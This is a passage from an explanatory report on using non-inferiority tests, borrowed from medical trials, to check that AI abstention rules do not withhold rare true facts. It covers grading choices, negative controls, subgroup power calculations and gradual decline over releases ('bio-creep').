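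The reverse mistake, labelling true claims as false, is the most serious because it can distort the results for both requirements. If an automatic checker marks undocumented truths as false, they drop out of the retention count, and the new rule gets credit for "avoiding errors" when it withholds them. A rule could then meet both requirements by suppressing the claims the test is meant to protect. Zhao and colleagues' manual check of "unsupported" facts showed that this risk is realistic. A claim without a source should therefore be labelled "unverified" and counted as neither true nor false.

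Small choices in grading can affect scores more than the change under test. Singh changed only the software filter that extracts a model's final answer from its response, and measured accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. The developer should choose the grading method before the test and keep it unchanged, and the people who check the labels should not know which rule withheld which claim.

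### Testing the test

Almost any rule might pass a poorly made test. In medicine, the best safeguard is to add a placebo group, which shows whether the trial could have detected an ineffective drug. A placebo group is often unethical, but a developer can run a deliberately bad abstention rule on recorded claims without harming anyone. For example, a rule that requires two sources should fail badly on facts that appear in only one document. If it passes, the facts are probably better documented than the developer thought, or many labels are wrong.

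If the old rule already withheld 70% of rare true claims, a new rule could pass the test while withholding about as many. Requiring a minimum retention rate as well as the margin would prevent this.

Even a carefully built test set leaves out facts that nobody recorded and under-represents facts whose only record is hard to find, because verifying a fact requires a document. Retention will therefore probably be higher on the test set than on the rarest facts in ordinary use. Checking claims against paper archives that the system cannot search reduces this bias. It also helps to report retention separately for facts with one document, two documents and so on. If retention falls steadily as the number of documents falls, the developer has reason to expect still lower retention for claims with no document the system can find.

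### More than one kind of rarity

Measures of rarity often disagree, so a developer may want to test several groups separately, such as facts about subjects with few page views, facts found in only one document, and facts recorded only in a less widely used language. A rule could pass the test on all rare claims combined while losing many true claims in one group.

If the rule must pass in every group, each test can still use the 2.5% level, for the same reason as before, but the study needs more claims. Suppose there are four groups and one test for false claims. To guarantee 90% power overall, each of the five tests needs 98% power. That takes about 645 true claims per group, or 2,580 in total if the groups do not overlap. If they overlap, the total can be smaller because one claim can count in more than one group.

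With a limited budget, the developer could run the formal test on two or three groups chosen in advance and report the others with their confidence intervals. A group with only 50 verified claims cannot pass a strict test, but it can still reveal a large loss. If a new rule loses 20 of those 50 truths and gains none, the problem is clear without 645 claims.

### Losses that build up over releases

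Small losses can add up even if each new release of a rule passes its test. Suppose a rule retains 80% of rare truths, and true retention falls by 2 percentage points with every later release. If the developer compares each release with the previous one on 420 claims, and 10% of outcomes change, each release has about a 50% chance of passing. After ten such releases have passed, retention is down to 60%.

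Medical researchers call this bio-creep, and they disagree about how common it is. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins of 174 trials. In the scenario they considered most relevant, a treatment that passed had a median 56% chance of being worse than its comparator. Much of that result comes from the scenario's assumption that 69% of new treatments were worse to begin with. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, found in simulations that bio-creep was rare unless the comparator's effect changed from one trial to the next.

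That exception may be common for AI systems. Developers replace models, search tools and document collections, so a rule that worked well last year may perform differently now. The optimistic simulations therefore offer little reassurance about abstention rules.

The remedy is to compare every release with the same reference rule. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, similarly recommends basing margins partly on the original placebo trials and not just on the latest comparison. In the example, the second release would be 4 points below the reference and have about a 10% chance of passing. The third would be 6 points below, beyond the margin, and have less than a 2.5% chance.

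Keeping the reference fixed is harder when the model changes, because a new model generates different claims. The developer can apply the old rule to the new model's claims if the rule still works with the new model's scores, though its threshold may need recalibrating. A second measure avoids this difficulty by using a fixed list of verified rare facts. The developer records what share of them appears in each release's output.

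Both measures are needed. Suppose the old model proposes the right answer for 40% of the facts on the list and the rule retains 80% of those, so users receive 32%. A new model proposes the right answer for 60%, but a stricter rule retains only 60% of those, so users receive 36%. The list shows an improvement, and users are better off, but they would have received 48% if retention had stayed at 80%, and only the retention test detects that loss.

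### Whether AI developers do this

No AI developer is publicly known to run a non-inferiority test on rare-fact retention. Companies publish few details of their internal release tests, so some may run one privately.

AI research has already used this statistical method. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared the accuracy of decision models using a 2-point margin fixed in advance and the same one-sided 2.5% significance level as the FDA. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a 3-point margin to test whether compressed models still solved about as many of 542 programming tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model passed clearly, but the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models narrowly missed significance at the 5% level.

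Such care seems unusual even for compression, where the test is much easier because public question sets already have answers. Singh audited 16 claims from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a margin in advance or came with the item-by-item results a reader would need to run the test.
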